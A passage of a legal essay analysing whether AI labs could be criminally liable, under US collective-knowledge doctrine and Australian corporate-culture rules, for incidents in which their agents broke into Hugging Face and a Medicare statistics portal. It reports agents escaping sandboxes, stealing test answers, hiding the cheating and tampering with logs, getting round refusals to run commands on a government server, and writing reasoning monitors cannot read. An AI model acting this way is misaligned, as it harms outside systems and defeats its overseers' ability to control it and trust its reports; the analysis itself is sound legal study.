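Federal criminal law adopted respondeat superior in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. An assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The railroad objected that a corporation cannot commit a crime and that a fine would really punish its innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. *Operational Agency*, an article on tracing fault through AI systems, notes that the Court rejected the old doctrine that corporations could not commit crimes (Mukherjee and Chang 2026).

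Under this rule, a prosecutor has to show that an employee or legal agent committed the offense within the scope of his work and meant at least partly to benefit the company. That person doesn't have to be senior, and the company may be guilty even if it told him not to do it. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland had disobeyed his instructions and threatened a supplier with the loss of Hilton's business. The Model Penal Code is narrower and, for most serious crimes, requires that the board or a senior manager took part in the offense, authorized it or recklessly tolerated it.

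Respondeat superior attributes an employee's guilt to the company, so a company isn't guilty under this doctrine if no employee had the required state of mind.

### The unreported withdrawals

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987) describes 31 withdrawals that James McDonough, a regular customer, made at the bank's Prudential branch in Boston between May 1983 and July 1984. On each occasion, he handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash worth more than that. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

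A willful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. The jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank on 31 counts.

The bank's knowledge was in dispute because its staff might not have realized that several small checks could add up to one reportable transaction. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the rule if any one employee knew it through his work. He said the jury could also combine what several employees knew. If employee A knew one facet of the requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all".

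The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Bownes answered that companies divide their operations, and the knowledge of them, into small parts, so what a company knows about an operation is the sum of those parts. A company therefore can't plead innocence by arguing that no single employee knew enough of the facts to understand them.

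The prosecution also had to prove that the bank acted willfully. For this, the judge told the jury it had to find either that one employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". It could not find willfulness by adding up what different employees knew. To judge indifference, the jury was to look at how the bank taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it, and responded when it learned of problems.

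The prosecution had evidence for both. A teller testified that one head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees suspected he was a bookie. The bank's memo and branch manual explained that multiple transactions could count together, and an auditor had discussed this with both head tellers.

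This evidence makes the case a weaker precedent than its famous instruction suggests, because the jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew. The bank also had a legal duty to file reports and did not file them. Most of the earlier decisions Bownes cited involved trucking companies, which also have detailed regulatory duties. The CFAA, by contrast, punishes people for entering a computer and does not require a lab to watch its agents.

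Bownes also let the jury consider how the bank behaved after the last withdrawal in the indictment, on July 31, 1984. On August 7 the bank learned that McDonough was under investigation and that his withdrawals were reportable. It still had time to report the July 31 withdrawal but did not. A jury could treat that failure as a sign that the bank had been indifferent earlier. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it started checking its records, which would help the company by the same reasoning.

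### How later courts limited the doctrine

The most important decision against collective knowledge came from a different appeals court, in Washington. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired Science Applications, an engineering contractor, to help write rules on recycling slightly radioactive materials. The contractor promised to avoid conflicts of interest but was also working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government, and won a judgment of about $6.5 million.

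In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Tatel (2010) set aside the fraud verdict because the trial judge had told the jury to combine all employees' knowledge "into one collective pool of information". The jury could therefore have found that the company knowingly committed fraud even if no employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. Tatel considered this negligence or mistake "by another name".

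The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and Tatel held that evidence about a company's systems and structure could prove either. Since the Act already covered companies that shield themselves from the facts by keeping employees in the dark, he saw no need for collective knowledge as well.

Tatel also distinguished the Boston case by saying that the bank's guilt had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. That isn't quite right, because the jury could have relied on organizational indifference instead. Both rulings still allow a court to blame a company for the way it is organized, but Tatel requires the organization to be reckless or deliberately ignorant, not just bad at passing on information.

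Courts have been even more skeptical of combining what different employees did or knew to establish a company's intent. Tatel cites a 1996 decision in a suit against Air France, which held that employees' separate acts of negligence cannot be combined into a wrongful corporate intent. The same court doubted in the government's 2009 case against Philip Morris that a jury could infer a plan to defraud merely because a company's public statements contradicted what its employees collectively knew.

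This skepticism makes sense. Facts known by different people can be combined, but an intention has to belong to somebody. If one guard knows the safe's combination and another knows when the alarm is off, their combined knowledge doesn't mean that either planned a robbery.

Collective knowledge therefore can't support a CFAA charge against a lab, because somebody has to have intended the access. Organizational indifference isn't enough either. Bownes accepted it as a form of willfulness under a banking regulation, but the Senate committee that put "intentionally" in the CFAA wanted the access to be the defendant's conscious objective. The collective knowledge doctrine would matter much more under a hacking law that required only recklessness.

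The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. Tatel interpreted a civil statute with its own definition of knowledge, so his decision does not overrule the Boston case. A criminal court elsewhere could follow either decision.

### Three employees at a lab

Suppose a lab runs a hacking test, and its agent gets onto the internet and breaks into a stranger's server. Before the test, three employees each knew something important.

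| Employee | What the employee knew | What the employee assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | The model had escaped from its test environment in 3 of its last 100 runs | This environment had no outside link |
| Engineer | This environment had an outside link | The model was an ordinary one with its safeguards on |
| Manager | The safeguards were off | The environment was sealed |

Without aggregation, each employee's knowledge still counts as the lab's, so in one sense the lab knows all three facts. But a prosecutor must find a single person with a guilty state of mind, and there isn't one. The researcher thought an escaped agent would have nowhere to go, the engineer saw no reason to fear the link, and the manager thought it was safe to turn the safeguards off. None of them saw a substantial risk to outsiders, so the lab was not reckless. It may well have been negligent, since a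 careful lab would have required the manager to ask the other two before the test.

With aggregation, the law treats the lab as one person who knew everything in the middle column. That person still didn't *know* that a break-in would happen, because the three facts together imply only roughly a 3% chance of an escape in any one run, and an escaped agent may not break into anything. Over a thousand runs an escape would be practically certain, which again raises the problem of how to treat large batches of tests.

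The employees' combined knowledge comes much closer to recklessness. Someone who knew all three facts and started the test anyway would have taken a substantial risk and would need a very good reason for it. But recklessness requires *conscious* disregard, and nobody at the lab inferred the risk from the facts. If a court thinks awareness of the underlying facts is enough, aggregation could make the lab reckless. If the defendant must have recognized the risk itself, the prosecutor has to pool the facts and then attribute to the lab an inference that no employee made. Bownes did not go that far. He approved adding up employees' knowledge of the parts of a reporting rule, which requires no further inference because the parts together make up the rule.

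Small changes to the facts would make the doctrine unnecessary. If the researcher had emailed the manager about the escapes and the engineer had mentioned the link at a planning meeting, the manager would have known everything, and the lab could be reckless under ordinary respondeat superior. If executives had told the researcher to keep quiet because they suspected a serious problem and preferred not to hear about it, a jury could find willful blindness.

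There is still a good argument for aggregation. A builder who works alone, knows that a cable runs through the wall and drills without his detector is at least reckless. Suppose he expands his business, so that one employee talks to the neighbor, another packs the van and a third drills. The risk to the cable is the same, and it seems odd that the firm can reduce its guilt by hiring more people.

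But the employee who drills without having heard about the cable has not decided to risk anything. The firm failed to pass on a message, which is normally called carelessness. If a legislature wants to punish that failure, it can make gross negligence a crime instead of treating the firm as if it knew what it was doing. Tatel's approach is better for the hypothetical lab. It still allows a finding of recklessness if the lab had good reason to suspect that its teams weren't sharing warnings and did nothing about it.

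OpenAI's position when it resumed its tests on July 7 was similar to the hypothetical, because different teams had seen the warning signs in May and early July. With aggregation, a prosecutor under a recklessness law could treat OpenAI as knowing about all the signs, without having to find out who approved the restart or what that person knew.

### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

So far, only people's knowledge has counted as a company's knowledge. During the break-ins, the agents had far more information about what was happening than anyone at the labs, and they often wrote down their reasoning. If that reasoning counted as the company's knowledge, it would be much easier to prove that the company had a guilty state of mind.

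Paul Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" shows how much would change if the agents were human employees. Liu reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, gave the same Senate hearing figures to which the exercise can be applied. With the substitution, about 1,200 OpenAI employees would have joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them would have taken part in breaking into Hugging Face. They would also have spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests and attempted to interfere with the logs. Prosecutors value evidence of a cover-up because it suggests that the defendants knew they were doing something wrong.

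The exercise shows that almost everything a hacking prosecution needs was present except a guilty human. It doesn't prove OpenAI guilty under current law, and Ohm didn't claim it does. He told the senators that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that depend on human intent, and he asked for new laws.

Even if the agents had been employees, OpenAI might have escaped conviction. An employee who steals the answers to a test his employer is running cheats the employer, so OpenAI could argue that the employee did not act for its benefit. A prosecutor would answer that the employee was doing his assigned job by forbidden means, much like Hilton's purchasing agent. Alston & Bird similarly describe rogue agents as systems that may simply pursue their assigned goal by methods beyond their authority. The prosecutor probably has the better argument, but a jury could disagree.

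The exercise also gives mixed results for Anthropic. An employee who did what Opus 4.7 did would have known the target was a real company but thought he was allowed to attack it. If a jury believed him, he would have a good defense. An employee who acted like Anthropic's internal research model would have stopped once he realized the company was real, which is roughly what the Senate committee in 1986 expected of people who entered a computer by mistake.

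### Whether an agent can know something on a company's behalf

Mukherjee and Chang describe the traditional view that an AI agent is property. On that view, its written reasoning is a company record, like footage from a security camera. If the camera records a burglary, the shopkeeper doesn't know about it until somebody watches the footage.

The law of agency supports this view. It attributes a legal agent's knowledge to his employer largely because he has a duty to pass on what he learns, and software has no such duty. The law also makes an exception when a legal agent acts entirely against his employer's interests, because someone who is embezzling, for example, can't be expected to report it. Painter told the senators that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal. AI agents that pursue their own plan and hide it from the lab resemble the embezzler, so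 the exception might protect OpenAI even if the law treated them as its legal agents.

However, the traditional view has the awkward consequence that a company can reduce its legal knowledge by automating its work. Suppose a bank replaces its tellers with an AI agent, which writes in its reasoning that a customer's withdrawals are reportable but that it won't report them because he is a good customer. Testimony that a head teller had made the same choice helped to convict the Bank of New England, but under the traditional view the agent's reasoning wouldn't count as the bank's knowledge.

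The bank could still be guilty of flagrant indifference if it never checked what the agent was doing. Counting everything an agent writes as company knowledge would create the opposite problem. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its September report. If the law treated the company as knowing everything in them, it would almost never count as ignorant of what its agents had done, and a knowledge requirement would work much like strict liability.

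A sensible compromise would be to attribute an agent's findings to the company when the company assigned the agent to find them. If a lab relies on an AI monitor to detect escapes and the monitor reports one, the lab shouldn't be able to claim ignorance because no human opened the alert. The rule wouldn't extend to the agent under test, because the lab did not rely on that agent to report its own misconduct. No court has adopted such a rule, but it would cover the automated bank without making the lab responsible for knowing every line of every transcript.

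Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", which uses the agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it without making the agent a legal person. After a harm, a court would examine three features of the system: how strongly it pursued goals, as a proxy for intent; how well it predicted consequences, as a proxy for foresight; and how its safety measures were designed, as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of who and what influenced the outcome, and use it to divide the blame among developers, companies that adapted or deployed the system, and users.

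They compare this to a device in Roman law. A slave was not a legal person, but his master could give him a fund to trade with. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered. For other deals, he was liable only up to the value of the fund.

Applied to the Hugging Face break-in, the method would lead a court to some useful evidence. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, had inadvertently rewarded it for going outside its limits, and had run it without classifiers or live monitoring. All of these resulted from people's choices. The agents' goal is a much less convincing stand-in for OpenAI's intent, because the agents were plainly working to get the answers, while OpenAI wanted an honest test result. Mukherjee and Chang could reply that the framework is meant to trace the agent's actions to human choices, not to replace those choices. But then the court still has to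 decide what those people intended or foresaw, which is the question it started with. The proposal would probably help more in a negligence suit, where the design of the safety measures matters directly.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, would change the agent's legal status. Its essay *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* uses the term "Fictive Approach" for judging an AI's action by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Ohm's exercise is an example. The essay grants that this approach is easy to adopt and matches the way people talk. But the comparison gets harder when agents do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and predicting almost perfectly what the copies are thinking. For example, it's not obvious whether 700 copies of a model should count as 700 conspirators or as one employee.

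The essay's preferred approach is to give agents actual legal duties, without necessarily giving them rights. This would matter to a lab because respondeat superior in civil law applies only when the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong), and something without duties can't commit one. If an agent had a legal duty to stay out of other people's computers, its break-in would be a wrong in itself, and a court could make the lab pay even if every human there had been careful.

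That is also the main objection to using the proposal in this way. For the lab, it is liability without fault, which a legislature could impose directly without creating a new category of legal actor. The Institute for Law & AI partly answers this objection by arguing that legal duties would also let courts develop rules suited to AI, including rules about mental states. Civil courts might manage with fairly rough rules of this kind, but a criminal court would need a much clearer account of what it means for a model to know or intend something before it could blame a company for the model's state of mind.

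The September suit against OpenAI seems to assume that the law has already taken this step. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. This would often be true of agents in the legal sense who are doing their jobs, but whether it is true of AI agents is the point in dispute.

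### Problems with using an agent's written reasoning

A court that treated an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge would still have to decide which parts to believe. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would not be okay, then explained away the evidence that it was on the real internet. A prosecutor would quote the first statement, and Anthropic would quote the second. People rationalize too, but lawyers can cross-examine a person about what he really thought.

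The records may also become harder to read. When a senator asked how soon AI systems might communicate in ways people can't follow, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety group Apollo Research, answered "Minus 12 months", according to Liu. Researchers had already found that one OpenAI model's reasoning was partly not in English and couldn't be fully understood. Hobbhahn said other models could perhaps learn to translate it, but called this a "very brittle solution". A September letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites reports that the company's changes had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, even harder to audit and more prone to deception.

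If a model's readable reasoning counted as the company's knowledge but its unreadable reasoning did not, a lab would be legally safer with a model nobody could understand. Treating the reasoning transcripts as ordinary evidence weakens this incentive, because a prosecutor would then ask which employees had read them and when, and whether the lab had a good reason for not reading the rest.

Investigators need the records to answer those questions. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for and had instead referred him to its published reports and to the reviews by METR and Redwood Research. Those sources contain a good deal about what the agents wrote, but a case about the company's own knowledge would depend more on its internal messages and on records of who opened which transcript.

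## The Medicare portal in Australia, 2026: fault found in a company's culture

Under Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code, a court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company because its culture tolerated the offense, without finding one guilty employee or adding up what several employees knew. Parliament passed this rule in 1995, with ordinary corporate crime in mind. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics website. Nobody has been charged, but the incident shows how the rule might apply to an AI lab.

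### What the agent did

OpenAI staff had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance. This happened on June 18 in the United States, before dawn on June 19 in Canberra.

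Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in September and said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests and had reached non-public files. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) checked this account against archived copies of the site's code. For more than a decade the portal had required no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also a guest mode. The code sent anyone who wanted the statistics to a guest address that required no password, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. The internal file names that Albanese mentioned may have come from the same public code, and the files that the agent supposedly wrote to the server may have been charts, which the site generated for every visitor who requested one.

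Martin wrote without the text of OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email describes more than a visit to an open address. OpenAI's security team wrote that a model had gotten the server to run commands by submitting them through the page where the public requests reports. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information. The test file is hard to explain as a chart, and Services Australia's staff confirmed that the site had a vulnerability. OpenAI also admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

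Both accounts could be right, since the agent may have entered through the guest address and then done things guests were not supposed to be able to do. The agent's logs would help settle this, but neither side had released them when Martin's article appeared.

### The email and the government's response

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. On September 10, the team emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

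Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have told those affected much sooner. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

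When Albanese announced the incident, he said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review, whose *Terms of Reference* included whether existing offenses and penalties were adequate.

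On November 10 the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations and promised a dedicated AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

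### The access offense and "restricted data"

The most relevant offense is section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, which carries up to two years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that a person intentionally caused unauthorized access to, or modification of, restricted data, and knew it was unauthorized.

"Restricted data" means data held on a computer and protected by an access control system. Without such a system there is no offense under this section, whatever the defendant wanted or knew. The government's description of the files as "non-public" therefore doesn't show that they were restricted data. Similarly, a visitor to a public office who reaches over the counter and reads papers in an unlocked drawer has read private papers without getting past a lock.

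If the agent only used the guest address, and that address served the files to anyone, the data was probably not restricted. The prosecution's case is stronger if the server let guests run reports but not read program files, and the agent got around that limit. The refusals that Albanese described suggest some kind of control, but a prosecutor would have to show that it protected the particular files the agent read. OpenAI's admission that the access was unauthorized helps prove a separate element of the offense.

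*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, also mentions section 477.2, on unauthorized modification of data. That offense does not require restricted data, and the agent's test file could count as a modification. But the defendant must know the modification is unauthorized. The defendant must also be at least reckless about whether it will impair the data or access to it, and a small test file probably impaired nothing.

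Australian law makes it easier to decide who caused the access. Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorized access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it". An OpenAI employee who gave an unsafeguarded agent a research task and an internet connection arguably did that. A prosecutor might therefore avoid the question that decided Amazon's appeal against Perplexity, which was who was using the tool.

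The Code's definition of intention is also wider than the one the U.S. Senate had in mind for the CFAA. Under the Code, a person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A lab that knew a break-in would happen would therefore have intended it, even if the lab did not want it. It is uncertain whether American law would also treat that knowledge as intention.

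OpenAI's staff don't seem to have had even that kind of intention. They did mean the agent to visit outside websites, so OpenAI can't argue, as it can about Hugging Face, that the agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox. But sending an agent to look up Medicare spending is very different from expecting it to read the server's program files. Knowledge is harder still to prove, because the offense required it in June and no published account shows that anyone at OpenAI noticed the access before August.

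### Corporate culture as intention or knowledge

Part 2.5 of the Code sets out how a company can be guilty. Section 12.2 attributes the physical acts of employees, officers and legal agents to the company if they were acting within the scope of their work or authority. Section 12.3 attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence".

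The section lists four ways to prove this permission. The table shows the evidence a prosecutor would probably look for inside a lab.

| What the prosecutor can prove | Useful evidence from a lab |
|---|---|
| The board carried out the conduct, or authorized or permitted the offense | Briefings or minutes showing that directors knew agents were entering outside systems and let the work continue |
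| A senior manager did so | A manager's approval of more runs after reading reports of earlier intrusions |
| The company's culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to violations | Supervisors who brushed warnings aside, or a team that kept counting answers as correct after learning that agents had stolen them |
| The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance | No rule about what agents may do on other people's websites, nobody assigned to check, or rules that staff broke without consequences |

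"Corporate culture" means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company generally or in the part where the relevant activity takes place. A prosecutor could therefore concentrate on one research team. A good written policy would not necessarily protect the company. Suppose a building firm's handbook requires workers to scan every wall, but the foreman mocks anyone who fetches a detector and pays a bonus for finishing early. The foreman's habits are better evidence of the firm's culture than the handbook.

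In OpenAI's case, the evidence would have to show what the culture was like by June 18. The June 26 alert about the package service and everything OpenAI's staff discovered in July came too late to prove earlier warnings. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May. If the team reported it and managers dismissed the report, that would be valuable evidence of tolerance, but the incident would be worth much less if the team thought it was a minor technical fault. The prosecutor would need the team's messages, the rules for internet research tasks, and testimony about what usually happened when somebody asked to stop a run.

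Evidence from after the incident is weaker, but a court could use it to infer what the company was like beforehand. Kwon told the inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a low double-digit percentage. A prosecutor would ask what the share was in June. OpenAI would point out that it now spends more than US$500,000 a day looking for past misconduct by its models, which a company indifferent to the law would not do. OpenAI took a month to notify Services Australia, which looks bad but is little evidence of how it supervised its agents in June.

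One legal problem with using section 12.3 against a lab is that it refers to a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", which suggests that somebody committed one. At the building firm, an employee who sees the neighbor's cable and cuts it because everyone there does has committed an offense. At OpenAI, the employee who started the research task may have had no guilty state of mind, and the AI agent can't commit an offense at all. A prosecutor could answer that the culture provisions exist to supply the missing mental state, so the employee only needs to have performed the physical act. The wording allows this answer, but a court might well prefer the narrower reading when the result is a criminal conviction.

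The other problem is that, where an offense requires intention or knowledge, section 12.3(5) prevents a prosecutor from relying on merely reckless conduct by the board or a senior manager but places no such limit on proof through culture. On a literal reading, a company could be guilty of knowing access because it failed to maintain a law-abiding culture, even though a reckless decision by its chief executive would not be enough. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that Parliament can't have meant this, and that a court can treat the company as having known about unauthorized access only if its culture at least tolerated it.

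Even with these difficulties, the provision covers a kind of company that American law can miss. Suppose a lab's managers make clear that nobody should ask how agents get their data, and the staff comply. An American prosecutor would have to find one person who intended the access or, if the offense required only knowledge, one who was willfully blind to it. An Australian prosecutor could argue that the practice was tacit permission. The Australian rule is narrower in another respect, because section 12.3 requires some permission or failure by the company, whereas respondeat superior can make an American company guilty through the conduct of one disobedient junior employee.

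### Adding up negligence

For crimes of negligence, section 12.4 allows a court to look at the company's conduct "as a whole" by combining the conduct of any number of employees, officers or legal agents, even if no individual was negligent. The prosecutor can use as evidence inadequate supervision or a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who needed it.

This would cover the earlier example of the researcher, the engineer and the manager who each knew one part of the danger. The Bank of New England objected that the jury might convict it for a poor communications network, but an Australian court may find negligence on that basis. The court can find the lab negligent for failing to make its staff talk to each other, without relying on the American doctrine of collective knowledge.

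Section 5.5 sets a high threshold. The conduct must fall so far short of reasonable care, and involve such a high risk, that it "merits criminal punishment". A prosecutor would argue that OpenAI gave a persistent agent an open internet connection without its usual safeguards and did not check what it had done for almost two months. OpenAI would answer that it had asked for research on medical spending, which gave no particular reason to expect an intrusion. Martin reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques on several data sites in May and June while doing similarly mundane tasks. This suggests the risk was higher than OpenAI's argument implies, although Transluce did not publish its findings until September.

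But section 12.4 applies only to offenses that require negligence, and section 478.1 requires intention and knowledge. Australia therefore has a good method for finding a whole company negligent, but the method does not apply to any general hacking offense.

### The case for charging OpenAI, and the obstacles

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be held accountable. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), he called OpenAI's cybersecurity woeful and said that preventing such hacks could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. This is an argument about negligence, which does not establish the offense even if he is right. It also fits the Hugging Face break-in better than this one, because an agent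 doing internet research needs some internet access. OpenAI could still have limited the agent to reading ordinary web pages, and a company that had thought about the risk might have done so.

Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT's School of Computing Technologies, said that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor social precedent. She also thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the models misaligned, because they are programmed to overcome obstacles. Her second point comes closer to supporting a case under section 12.3. If staff knew that their training produced agents that treated a refusal as another obstacle, and kept releasing them onto the open web, a jury might conclude that the company tolerated the consequences. The prosecutor would need evidence that staff knew this by June.

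Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, told the magazine that AI agents are "a poor fit" for the access offense. He thinks it will be very difficult to prove the deployer's fault when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee. Part 2.5 gives the prosecutor another way to prove the company's fault, but it doesn't remove Hattie's objection, because tolerating a risk that agents might misbehave falls short of permitting them to break into restricted data.

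OpenAI's location abroad is only a limited legal obstacle. Australia's computer offenses apply to conduct abroad if a result of the conduct occurs in Australia, and the output of data from an Australian government server would probably be such a result. A foreign company has a defense if the country where it acted has no corresponding offense, but the United States has one in the CFAA. If the conduct took place wholly abroad, the Attorney-General must also consent to the prosecution.

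The practical obstacles are greater. The messages and witnesses that would show what OpenAI's culture was like are mostly in the United States, and Sparke Helmore warns that evidence is hard to collect because these offenses cross borders. Prosecutors could ask American authorities for help, but they would be asking for a large part of the company's internal communications to prove something as vague as its culture.

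They would also have few precedents to follow. The Australian Law Reform Commission's 2020 report on corporate crime found that courts had seldom considered Part 2.5. This is partly because Parliament has excluded Part 2.5 from parts of its corporate and competition legislation, where other attribution rules apply. A prosecutor would have to test an unfamiliar theory of corporate fault in a case where it is unclear whether the data was restricted and the Prime Minister has called the direct effects minor.

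The likely penalty is a weak incentive too. Under the general formula for fining companies, the maximum fine for an offense with a two-year prison term was about A$198,000 in June 2026. OpenAI is spending more than three times that each day on its review of past incidents. Walsh has said it is almost impossible to fine such companies enough, and wants the people in charge to face criminal liability. But an executive would have to be personally guilty, and the company's culture can't substitute for his own intention or knowledge.

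### A proposed offense of failure to prevent

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that more incidents are likely and that regulation should create incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed. Its eighth recommendation is that officials consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offense, or both. A company would commit the offense if a model it was responsible for developing behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent this.

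Australia already has an offense of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been guilty if an employee or other associate pays a bribe for the company's benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version would avoid most of the difficulties with section 478.1. The model's conduct would trigger the offense, so the prosecutor would not need to find an employee who committed a crime or persuade a jury that the company's culture amounted to knowledge.

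Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". A person who hands around a gun without checking it is careless even if he believes it is empty, and the proposed offense would treat a lab similarly. A lab that took every reasonable step would be innocent, however much damage its agent did.

The recommendation's phrase "reasonable steps" sounds like the standard in an ordinary negligence suit, which is lower than the gross lapse that section 5.5 requires. The text does not specify whether the prosecution or the company must prove what steps the company took, and it is unclear whether reading program files on a statistics server would count as harmful conduct. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

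The wording also covers only companies responsible for developing a model. OpenAI both built and ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so this limit would not have excluded it. A company that bought the same agent and carelessly deployed it on the internet would fall outside the offense, while the developer might be held liable for a deployment it did not control.

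## The AI Agent Accountability Act, 2026: recklessness for operators, negligence for developers

Australian officials have so far only recommended considering a new offense. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced a bill on October 1, 2026 that would amend the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would hold operators to roughly a recklessness standard and developers to roughly a negligence standard. Early accounts of the bill's wording conflict in ways that would affect the outcome of many cases.

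### The hearing and the announcement

The day before, Hawley had chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", where Paul Ohm and Chris Painter testified. Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a company makes such a product recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the company should be responsible. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes him as pushing for strict developer liability, which would go further than his bill.

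Most other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. On September 29, President Trump had met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Hawley is at odds with the White House and much of his party, so the bill may well not pass.

Reports also differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had. But Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses only the word "announced", and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, referred a day later to plans to introduce it. The senators had probably only announced the bill by October 2, in which case it had no number yet, because the Senate assigns one on introduction.

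The most detailed account of the bill's tests is a Chinese-language article, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). 葉 compiled it from foreign wire reports for a Taiwanese news service, so its wording may not match the bill's. The table compares it with two American accounts.

| Account | Test for operators | Test for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Roll Call, on what Hawley announced on September 29 | Reckless deployment (by "users") | Reckless design |
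| 葉, October 2 | Knowing that the agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss | Failing to implement reasonable safeguards, when the developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| LaCasse, October 2 | Not described | Liability if the developer's agents "are found responsible for committing hacking incidents" |

The first account describes a recklessness standard for developers, the second describes negligence, and the third does not specify a degree of fault. Hawley may have changed the draft between September 29 and October 1, or "reckless" may have been a loose summary. The rest of this analysis follows the Chinese account because only that account separates the elements.

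### Whose recklessness?

The operator test combines two mental states, knowledge and recklessness, but it is unclear whether the recklessness must be the operator's or the agent's. The Chinese phrase for recklessness literally means "regardless of the consequences", which could describe how an agent behaves.

If the recklessness is the agent's, a prosecutor must prove that the operator was practically certain his agent would behave recklessly. That is hard to prove, and whoever restarted OpenAI's tests on July 7 would almost certainly be innocent. Courts also have no method for deciding whether a model consciously disregarded a risk. The Institute for Law & AI's point about torts applies here too, because the law has not established which risks agents may take.

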